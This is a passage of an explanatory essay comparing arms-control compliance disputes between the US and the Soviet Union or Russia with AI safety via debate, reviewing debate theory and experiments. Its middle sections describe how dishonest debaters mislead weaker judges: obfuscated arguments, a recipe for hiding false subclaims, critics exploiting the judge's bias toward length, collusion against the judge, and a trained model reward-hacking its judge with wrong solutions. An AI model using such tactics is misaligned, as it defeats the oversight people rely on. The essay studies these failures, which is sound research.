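# Arms-control compliance disputes as precedent for AI debate between rival states

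## The disputes and the AI procedure they are compared with

Arms-control treaties between rival states limit weapons that each side has reasons to keep and to hide. A compliance dispute is a disagreement over whether a state has met an obligation under such a treaty. Since 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have argued such disputes in joint bodies that the treaties created. In AI debate, a newer idea from AI safety research, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a less capable judge decides which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check directly.

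Suppose two rival states use AI debate. Each fields a debater, an AI system that argues its own state's side, and both have inspected the judge and found nothing in it that favors the other. Based on half a century of similar arguments between diplomats, what result should they expect?

### The treaties and their bodies

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) by signing two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. According to NTI, a nonprofit group that works on nuclear and other weapons, any future early-warning radar also had to be on the edge of the country's own territory and face outward. The Interim Agreement limited strategic offensive arms,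 chiefly the launchers of long-range missiles. The two countries discussed both agreements in the Standing Consultative Commission, where a commissioner from each side led a delegation in private talks. The commission's charter covered questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The commission was the first of several consultative commissions, joint bodies in which the parties to a treaty discuss compliance and act only by agreement.

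The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) banned the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. For its first 13 years, each side could send inspectors to the other's missile bases. The treaty's consultative body, the Special Verification Commission, had to meet whenever either party asked.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut the number of warheads on long-range missiles and bombers by nearly half, and was in force from 1994 to 2009. The rules of its Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission closely followed those of the INF commission. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, the main additions were meant to make the new body quicker. For example, a party had 14 days to answer a request for a session, while the older rules set no deadline.

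The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has many members, and its *Article VIII* gives them a standing organization in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with a conference of all the member states, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. Under *Article IX*, any member may request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The Executive Council then reviews the inspectors' report and addresses, among other things, whether "any non-compliance has occurred". None of the American-Soviet treaties gave an outside body that task.

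### How each state watched and judged the other

In 1972 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was ready to let the other's inspectors in. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, told senators that secrecy was "a national asset" to the Soviets, who expected something in return for giving any of it up (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979). The Soviets had rejected a 1964 American proposal to freeze the number of missiles and bombers, purportedly because it required extensive inspection on the ground.

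The 1972 agreements relied on national technical means, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. The sensors' capabilities also influenced what the treaties limited. Around 1966, American planners began shifting from limits on missiles to limits on launchers, because launchers were easier to monitor from a distance.

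The treaties were written on the assumption that a state that gathers its own evidence will usually judge it too. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) points out that they created no independent organization to collect data, adjudicate disputes or enforce compliance. Each party decided for itself whether the other was complying. According to Graybeal, US intelligence agencies reported what the Soviet Union was doing, policy officials decided whether this amounted to a "violation" and what to do about it, and the president chose which issues went to the commission. Soviet diplomats therefore heard an accusation only after Washington had made a political decision about it.

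Later treaties added data exchanges and inspections, but each state still did its own analysis. Podvig and Woolf write that compliance assessments "are almost always a matter of judgment" because the data may be ambiguous and the treaty may not clearly cover the case.

Detection seems to have gone well. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems between the two powers, those of the INF Treaty, START and its successor New START. These systems caught the few known attempts at serious violations. This record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it would look the same if other violations had never been discovered. Still, the famous disputes were about things that one side had already seen. The states disagreed about what the facts were or whether they broke the treaty, and AI debate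 might help at this stage.

### What AI debate is

In Irving and colleagues' version, both debaters receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names the winner, having been told, for example, to choose the debater "who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

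The hope behind the procedure is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One example in the paper is the question of where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of the passport, because a debater had a reason to bring it up. The judge also hears only part of what could be said about Alaska and Bali, because the debaters follow a single line of argument until they reach a point small enough for the judge to check. Against a strong opponent, a false answer should fail at some step in that argument. A dispute over a missile's range might narrow in the same way to one test flight, and then to one reading from one radar.

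Irving and colleagues write that whether the claim is true in a given setting is an empirical matter. They supported the claim with a theorem about idealized debaters, a small experiment in which a program judged images of handwritten digits, and some informal games between people. In those games, two players argued over whether a photograph that the judge could not see showed a cat or a dog, and the honest player usually won. The paper left formal experiments of that kind to future work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda also from 2018, left open whether the claim holds for statements that are not easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Both questions are important for arms control, where much of the evidence is secret and the debaters would belong to states with a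 great deal at stake.

The proposal also requires that any evidence debaters show the judge be genuine, a condition that states will find awkward. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. States often hold evidence that they would rather not reveal, because it would expose the sources and methods they used to obtain it. Graybeal thought that protecting these should be the dominant consideration in deciding what to make public.

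### Where the two differ

In both procedures, two well-informed opponents each have a motive to find flaws in the other's case. But a consultative commission had no judge, and the accused state was one of its two members, so nothing could pass without that state's consent. Diplomats therefore had to persuade their opponent, whereas an AI debater needs to persuade only the judge. The Executive Council of the Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to a judge, though it acts by the votes of member states, which have their own interests.

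The parties wanted things besides winning the argument. In the 1980s, Podvig and Woolf note, an accusation about a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk helped the Reagan administration answer critics of its own missile-defense program. In the 2000s, the United States apparently chose not to press a complaint about a new Russian missile that would normally have counted as a violation of START. Graybeal warned that the Soviets might use the commission to learn how good American intelligence was. A zero-sum score in AI debate would not remove such motives, because the government that fields a debater can still tell it what to concede, what to hold back and what to find out.

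The debaters also get their sides differently. In the 2018 proposal, they choose their own answers and may both choose the same one, and Irving and colleagues hoped that training would lead both to tell the truth. A guilty state would instead assign its debater a side to defend, much as a lawyer is assigned one in court. This does not rule out debate, since the digit experiment also assigned one player to lie and tested whether the honest player could win, but a judge should expect a determined defense of false answers. Irving and colleagues also envisioned training by self-play, in which a system practices against copies of itself and so meets an opponent of equal skill. Two rival states may field systems of quite unequal skill, and the better one could be defending the false answer.

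Finally, losing an argument in a commission had no automatic effect. In training, a debater that loses is adjusted, which is how the procedure is supposed to reward honesty. A state that lost in the Standing Consultative Commission could carry on as before because, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the commission could not impose sanctions "or any other repercussions". The other side could only apply diplomatic pressure and, in the end, withdraw, which the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* allowed on six months' notice. The Executive Council can do more because it may take measures "to redress the situation" and make recommendations to the conference of all members. A verdict in an AI debate would have only the force that the states had agreed beforehand to give it.

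### Three measures of success

A procedure for settling compliance disputes can succeed in three senses:

- It reaches a correct finding, one that fits the facts and the treaty.
- It reaches a finding that both sides accept.
- It brings about a return to compliance, so that the forbidden activity stops.

Research on AI debate has focused mostly on reaching correct findings. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models debate as a formal game and defines "debate error" as the deviation between the debate's outcome and the true answer to the question. This definition applies only when a true answer exists. The question of how far a missile flew has one, but the question of whether a vaguely worded clause covers that missile may not. In that case, a procedure can at most offer an interpretation that both states will accept.

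The three measures often give different results. Under START, the two governments agreed to distinguish the Russian missile from its near-identical predecessor by painted markings on the launcher and a red box on the missile's container. Podvig and Woolf believe that both governments were fully aware the missile could be considered a violation. The governments accepted this outcome without a finding on the charge. In the dispute over another Russian missile, the 9M729, Podvig and Woolf judge that the American evidence was by all indications convincing, which would make the finding correct. Russia still denied the charge, and the INF Treaty ended in 2019.

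When the accused state is innocent, success means that the accuser drops the charge and both states stay in the treaty, not that the accused returns to compliance. A procedure that only ever produced concessions from the accused would be a bad one.

### What a few cases can show

Podvig and Woolf examine three disputes, which they describe as an illustrative subset. In all three, the United States raised the concern or had grounds to. They say their general conclusions would also apply to Soviet and Russian complaints, but they do not test this.

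The whole record is much larger. For SALT I alone, Graybeal listed for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee eight issues that the United States had raised by 1979 and five that the Soviet Union had raised. Graybeal, a former U.S. commissioner, considered only one of the Soviet issues legitimate. Most questions that came before the commissions were technical, and an explanation or a change of procedure could settle them in private. The famous disputes are the ones that were not settled in private, so they are a poor guide to how often the commissions failed.

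It is also hard to tell which findings were correct, because the truth later became known in only some cases. The Soviet Union eventually conceded that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation. But when Podvig and Woolf wrote about the 9M729, the United States had not released its evidence that the missile Russia tested at long range was the same one it deployed, so outsiders could not check the charge. Outsiders can see whether two states accepted a finding and whether a treaty survived, so history is better evidence about acceptance and compliance than about correctness.

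Political conditions also differed between the cases. Podvig and Woolf conclude that how a dispute ends depends primarily on how committed the parties are to arms control. The Soviet concession came when the Soviet leadership wanted further treaties, while the dispute over the 9M729 missile continued through years of worsening relations. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the forum from the effect of politics.

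A single case can still show that a failure is possible and how it happened, which is often what the designer of a procedure needs to know. If a state could not prove a true charge without exposing its sources, a procedure for such charges has to deal with that problem, even if it is rare. How well the lesson applies to AI debate depends on what caused the failure. AI systems may well relieve diplomats' shortage of time or expertise, but they would do much less about a government's wish to keep a secret or its loss of interest in the treaty.

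## How AI debate reaches a verdict and how often it is right

AI debate aims to help a judge reach a correct verdict on a question the judge could not answer alone. The case for it rests partly on mathematical arguments about ideal debaters and partly on experiments, in which debate has often made judges somewhat more accurate but sometimes less accurate.

### Splitting a claim until the judge can check it

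In recursive debate, a debater supports a claim by splitting it into subclaims that would together prove it. The opponent picks one to attack, and the debater splits that one in the same way. They continue until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check. The judge checks only this last point, and that finding decides the whole debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the task of counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose the first debater, Alice, claims there are 78,499. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong. Bob, her opponent, picks a half with a wrong figure, and Alice must divide that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing over whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check the arithmetic in each round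 and test that last number. If Alice had given the true total and true figures throughout, all of Bob's challenges would have failed.

The same halving works for a long calculation, such as a simulation of a missile's flight. Alice gives the missile's position and speed at the midpoint and at the end, Bob says which half contains an error, and they keep halving that part until they disagree about a single step. The method works only if the calculation always gives the same result from the same starting point and both sides accept that starting point.

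The judge in a debate needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob names one step that does not follow from its inputs. If the calculation has a million elementary steps, the judge reads about 23 bits: 20 to learn which step Bob named, one for its result and two for its inputs. The judge trusts the unread steps only because Bob, who wants to win, did not object to them, so the saving depends on Bob's ability to find the error.

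### The 2018 theorem and its assumptions

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts questions by the computing resources they require, to work out how hard a question such a judge can settle. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Theorists roughly equate this with being fast enough to carry out. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with an amount of memory that grows polynomially, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns is in PSPACE, and so is counting a vast collection of objects when each one is easy to check.

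By the theorem, every question in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer after a polynomial number of turns of optimal debate.

The proof adds one turn at a time. Without help, a polynomial-time judge can answer only questions that are easy to solve. With one adviser, Alice, the judge can also settle questions that have a short proof, because she can supply the proof for the judge to check. If an opponent, Bob, may reply, the judge can settle whether Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is a statement" or "for every reply" condition, and with a polynomial number of turns the judge can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE. Similarly, a Go novice cannot tell whether a professional's opening move is good, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

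The result depends on strong assumptions:

- Both debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best available move.
- The judge is a fixed algorithm that makes no mistakes on the final point.
- The question has a definite answer, and everyone accepts the rules that lead to it.
- Any evidence that the debaters reveal is genuine.

Irving and colleagues call the comparison with real debates an analogy and do not expect practical systems to handle all of PSPACE. The theorem gives the designer of a treaty procedure a reason to think that having a judge weaker than the debaters does not by itself make debate unworkable, but it gives no estimate of how often a real debate would reach the correct verdict.

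### Obfuscated arguments

The limits on real debaters' computing power turned out to matter a great deal. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters at first got by on ordinary tricks, such as giving vague answers or changing a word's meaning halfway through, but new rules dealt with many of these. To counter shifting meanings, for example, the rules for AI debaters include cross-examination. The organizers save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which has no information about what part of the argument is now in dispute.

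The researchers found no debate rule that prevents obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments split into so many hard steps that neither the opponent nor the judge can find the flaw. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 subclaims, one of which is false. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which subclaim is. If her opponent, Bob, picks a subclaim at random for the judge to check, it is true 99% of the time and Alice wins. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 95 subclaims. If each subclaim consists of 100 smaller ones, a single check finds the flaw one time in 10,000.

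The judge cannot solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments are often long too. A dishonest Bob can claim that an honest argument has a flaw he cannot locate, which is what an honest Bob would say about a false argument. If the judge starts out thinking it equally likely that exactly one of the 100 subclaims is false or that none is, checking one at random and finding it true lowers the probability that the argument is flawed only from 50% to 49.7%.

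Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a very large number, is not prime, but its factors are unknown. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. They thought a judge might learn to recognize this trick. The physics arguments worried them more because the honest and dishonest ones looked alike.

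They also describe a general recipe for dishonest debaters. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues for it. After many repetitions, the argument is likely to contain several false subclaims that nobody has identified. A state's debater could do this with an estimate of a missile's range that relies on dozens of plausible assumptions about engine, fuel and payload.

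One solution is to have the debaters write out the whole argument. In the protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), an honest debater with only polynomial computing time can win against an opponent with unlimited time. But the written argument must be complete enough to answer every plausible objection in advance, so the debaters can no longer go straight to the point in dispute.

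### Prover-estimator debate

A different solution lets the honest side express doubt without locating the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the debaters unequal roles. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, assigns a probability to each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the last level, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate. Alice earns points only if she names the direction of Bob's error correctly, and in proportion to its size.

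Bob can say that exactly one of the 100 subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 99% probability of being true, but the argument as a whole fails. Alice has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, but she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Whichever subclaim she picks is almost certainly true, and for a true subclaim Bob's 99% is off by only one percentage point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument.

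An honest Alice now has the harder task, because Bob can attack a true argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its subclaims. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore requires stability: small errors about the subclaims must not have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, a split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ therefore means a more stable split. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works and the conclusion follows the majority, ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs 100 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each could make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

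An honest estimator can still defeat a false argument when stability fails, but an honest prover with only unstable arguments loses. The assignment of roles would therefore matter a great deal in a treaty dispute. If the accusing state's debater is the prover, a violator escapes when the true charge against it depends on an unstable argument. If the accused state has to prove its compliance, an innocent state loses when its true defense is unstable.

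The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so some verdicts can be wrong. The computing power that the proof allows the estimator grows roughly in proportion to 2 to the power of 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so in practice debaters would have to split a claim into a few parts at a time. The July 2026 version of the theorem corrects an error that resulted from how an earlier version, circulated in 2025, defined stability.

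### Sensitive debate

In October 2026 some of the same researchers published simpler rules for the same kinds of questions in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the split is too sensitive, meaning that a few errors could overturn the conclusion, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

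Their example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 of them support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so Alice must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of exposing a lie. If Alice instead says 50 papers support the claim, it fails if she is wrong about even one, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can win just by pointing this out.

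With several levels of splitting, these chances multiply. At one in four per level, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie over three levels. Repeating the debate about 190 times would raise this to 95%. By comparison, an exhaustive check would cover almost a million points if each claim were split into 99 subclaims at each of the three levels. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better without further assumptions about how human judgments behave.

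The main improvement for a treaty dispute is that the guarantee holds for each individual question. A procedure that is reliable only on average would do little to reassure a state that faces one serious accusation in a decade. Honest play is also each side's best strategy whatever the other side does, while in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

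Some real charges would fit these rules well. For example, a state might charge that a missile flew farther than the treaty allows, that it flew from a ground launcher, and that it is the model the accused state has deployed. If the charge is false, at least one of these three claims is false, and picking one at random finds a false claim at least a third of the time. An intelligence assessment that adds up dozens of weak indications, any one of which could change the conclusion, would lose under these rules even if it was correct.

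### Experiments up to 2025

The earliest numbers come from the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six randomly chosen pixels. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. In that version, the dishonest player had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. When the dishonest player could change its answer during the game, the honest player won 74.4% of the time. A procedure for treaty disputes could use the same rule and require each state to commit to a specific account before it sees the other side's evidence.

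Later experiments used written questions and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes the work of 2023 and 2024, reporting that judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence.

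Much of that advantage came from access to evidence. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a passage that the judge could not see, and debate helped because the debaters showed the judge the relevant lines. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave the judge the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed.

### AI judges on code and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested debate on tasks where the judge could see everything. One AI model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. Another copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles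 from a test called ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from a few example grids. The debaters were sometimes much more capable than the judge. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone, while its judge could solve only 12.5%.

The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and recognizing wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last column of the table shows the share of correct debate verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself.

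| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy, in points | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. The size of the gain also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the first pair gained only 7.3 points.

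Elasky and colleagues think debate helps if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and if the judge treats the critic's objection as something to check. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge mostly summarized what the critic had said. Neither condition held in those pairs, so five pairs are too few to show which one matters more.

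In the successful pairs, the judges mainly became better at rejecting wrong solutions. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. This suggests that a treaty body should test whether long exchanges improve verdicts before committing the time and disclosing the evidence they require. The result does not refute the theory of recursive debate, because the judges read a short exchange about a solution they had already been given.

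### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge in a dispute between rival states will probably know something about both and may already favor one side's account. Irving and colleagues listed such bias among their reasons to worry about debate. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. A debate that follows a single line of argument may also rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

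Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on claims about COVID-19. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half skeptical of them, assessed claims before and after two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, by about seven points in both groups. With a single AI consultant, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among the mainstream judges, 8.6% of debates turned a correct answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of sessions with the consultant.

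Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a larger experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. For each question, the researchers assigned one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 to defend a true statement and another to defend a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges were a range of AI models and 507 people without special expertise, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general topic.

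Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, a statistically significant gain, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who dealt with a consultant. The comparison somewhat overstates debate's advantage, because the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing and so had more room to improve. With only about a hundred people in each condition, the nine-point gap between the final scores could easily be due to chance. The finding is more convincing alongside that of Rahman and colleagues, whose judges improved from a higher starting point. But after hearing both sides, judges were still wrong about 42% of the time in this experiment and 30% in theirs, which would be alarming for accusations that can end a treaty.

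More confident judgments were somewhat more accurate. Accuracy rose to 74% when Carro and colleagues counted only judgments made with confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

Debate did not reliably make AI judges more accurate. Among judges given no starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed some judges to start from a true or a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started with a false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it started with a true one, so debate pushed both groups further toward their starting belief. The researchers may have confused the judges by asking them both to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it for good reasons.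 Under the same instructions, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its false beliefs, and its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

Panels of judges did better when they voted than when they had to agree. Weighting human judges' votes by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the experiment. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after the debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of identical models that did not have to agree, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Consultative commissions act only by agreement, and a treaty body that required its AI judges to agree could lose correct verdicts in this way.

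### Why the two 2026 experiments disagree

Elasky and colleagues found clear gains for AI judges in three of five pairs. Carro and colleagues found a significant gain for only one of five commercial models when the judges had no starting belief, and lower accuracy for all three small open models.

The tasks explain part of the difference. A critic of a computer program can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through that input. The statements in the October experiment were about facts that had probably appeared in the AI judges' training data. Judges that had not been told what to believe could often answer correctly without a debate, so a debate could add little and might mislead them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

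It also matters whether the critic is free to agree. In the May experiment, the critic could agree with a correct solution, so the judge often heard no case for the wrong answer. In the October experiment, one debater always had to defend a false statement. Carro and colleagues see their result as extending the failures that Elasky and colleagues found when the critic had no advantage over the judge. But Elasky and colleagues warn that their test for when debate helps does not transfer cleanly to debates with assigned sides.

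In a treaty dispute, as in the October experiment, the debaters are assigned their sides. Where the judge can check a point directly, the dispute is also like the May experiment, so the gains from May are the better guide for narrow technical questions, such as whether a calculation follows from agreed data. The gains would probably be smaller on broader questions, where a state's debater will defend its government's answer whether or not it is true.

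### Debaters trained to win, and advisers who may concede

Most of these experiments used AI systems without special training in debate, but a state would presumably train its debater to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as its score rose. When training included a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

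The success depended on a 150-word limit for each critique. In early trials without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules constrain them. Two rival states that had both inspected the judge could each practice against it, so they would need to agree on such limits beforehand.

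Another line of research has the AIs collaborate instead of compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues had two AI advisers with different answers look for the exact point on which they disagreed, and allowed either to adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The method resembles a consultative commission more than a trial. It assumes that the advisers are honest, and Jiang and colleagues say that it is as vulnerable as debate when one of them is not. An accused state that has broken the treaty could tell its adviser never to concede.

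### What the test questions leave out

In all of these experiments, debaters had no reason to withhold good evidence. The experiments with hidden passages came closest to a treaty dispute, because the judge depended on what the debaters chose to quote. In a treaty dispute, however, showing evidence can expose a state's sources and methods. Recursive debate makes this worse because it narrows the dispute to one specific piece of evidence, which the judge then asks to see.

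The questions also had known answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy. A question about a vaguely worded treaty clause may have no correct answer. Cross-examination can hold a debater to one meaning of its words, but it cannot establish what the negotiators meant by the clause. An experiment could still measure whether judges interpret such a clause consistently.

Finally, the AI debaters in these experiments did not represent governments. The two sides were usually copies of the same model, whereas rival states may use systems of unequal skill. Rival states might also share interests that lead their debaters to collude against the judge. Prover-estimator debate protects an honest estimator only if the estimator can use somewhat more computing power than the prover. A state with a much weaker AI industry could be telling the truth and still lack that computing power.

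## Setting up a forum: the Standing Consultative Commission

A state that suspects a violation needs somewhere to raise it and a partner who has agreed to listen. American and Soviet negotiators agreed in late 1969 to create a standing body for such questions, more than two years before they signed the SALT I agreements. The Standing Consultative Commission first met in Geneva on May 30, 1973. It had no judge. By the American account, it still settled nearly every question either side raised in its first six years, but it settled much less in the 1980s.

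### Nine rules and no judge

At that first meeting, the two commissioners approved nine short regulations, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee later printed in full. Each government sent a commissioner with as many advisers as it thought necessary. The commissioners took turns presiding. They told each other in advance, "when possible", what they planned to raise, but either could bring up any matter within the commission's competence without notice. They could set up working groups and write to each other between sessions. The proceedings were private, and the commission could not publish them unless both commissioners agreed.

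The regulations did not provide for a vote, a deadline for answering or an outside arbiter. The commission did not have to reach a conclusion, although its members could put the results of a discussion in writing "if necessary". A separate memorandum required at least two sessions a year and let either commissioner call an extra one. When the commissioners disagreed, they could keep talking, refer the matter to their governments or drop it.

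The commission spent only a small part of its time on compliance. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told the senators that it spent far more time putting the agreements into effect. For example, the commissioners worked out how each side would destroy surplus launchers, and at the start of every session they exchanged figures on what each had destroyed.

This routine could also correct the accuser's mistakes. Under the Interim Agreement, once Soviet submarines carried more than 740 missile launchers, the Soviet Union had to retire an older launcher for each new one. In 1975 American intelligence expected the Soviets to report that they had exceeded 740 by six. The Soviets reported 23, which American analysts checked and found correct. A debater trained only to win would not have disclosed the 17 launchers that the Americans didn't expect.

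### How Washington chose its questions

Several committees studied a possible breach before the president decided whether to raise it. A working group from the agencies concerned made a recommendation, which the heads of those agencies sometimes reviewed. The same committees then guided what the commissioner said in Geneva.

U.S. officials had no fixed criteria for deciding which questions to raise. When Senator Edmund Muskie asked about guidelines, Buchheim offered a few common-sense ones. The United States should not raise a question that was trivial, had no connection with the terms of an agreement, would expose its sources and methods, or would take more intelligence effort than it was worth. Buchheim thought officials should decide everything else case by case. Graybeal, his predecessor, compared the choice to chess because officials had to think several moves ahead and look at their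 own country's programs before accusing the other side.

This screening kept at least one false charge out of the commission. In 1975 analysts looked into signs that the Soviets might be blinding American satellites with something like a laser. They concluded that large fires at breaks in Soviet gas pipelines had produced the signs. Several American newspapers and magazines reported a violation anyway.

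Senator John Glenn worried that the same screening could suppress true charges. He argued that an administration that had spent millions promoting a treaty would hardly want to bring up major violations soon afterward. Graybeal replied that officials who believed in a treaty had every reason to clear up doubts early, because unresolved suspicions would undermine it. The senators had no way to test either view, since the executive branch did not give Congress the minutes of the meetings where officials weighed which questions to raise.

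Any AI debate between states will also have this earlier stage. AI systems might help analysts recognize a pipeline fire sooner, but a debate can test only the charges a government decides to bring.

### Fourteen questions and how they ended

In July 1979 the State Department published an account of the questions the two sides had raised about the 1972 agreements, eight American and six Soviet. Graybeal counted only five Soviet questions, leaving out one about American radars that the Soviets raised in October 1978, after Graybeal had left the commission. The table groups all 14 by how they ended, though a few fit more than one group.

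| How it ended | Question | Raised by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | New silos at Soviet missile sites | US | The Soviets called them launch-control posts, and the US came to agree |
| Explained | Disused Atlas and Titan-I missile launchers | USSR | The US gave details showing that it could not quickly reactivate them |
| Explained | Radar on Shemya Island, Alaska | USSR | The US discussed it and believed that this removed the concern |
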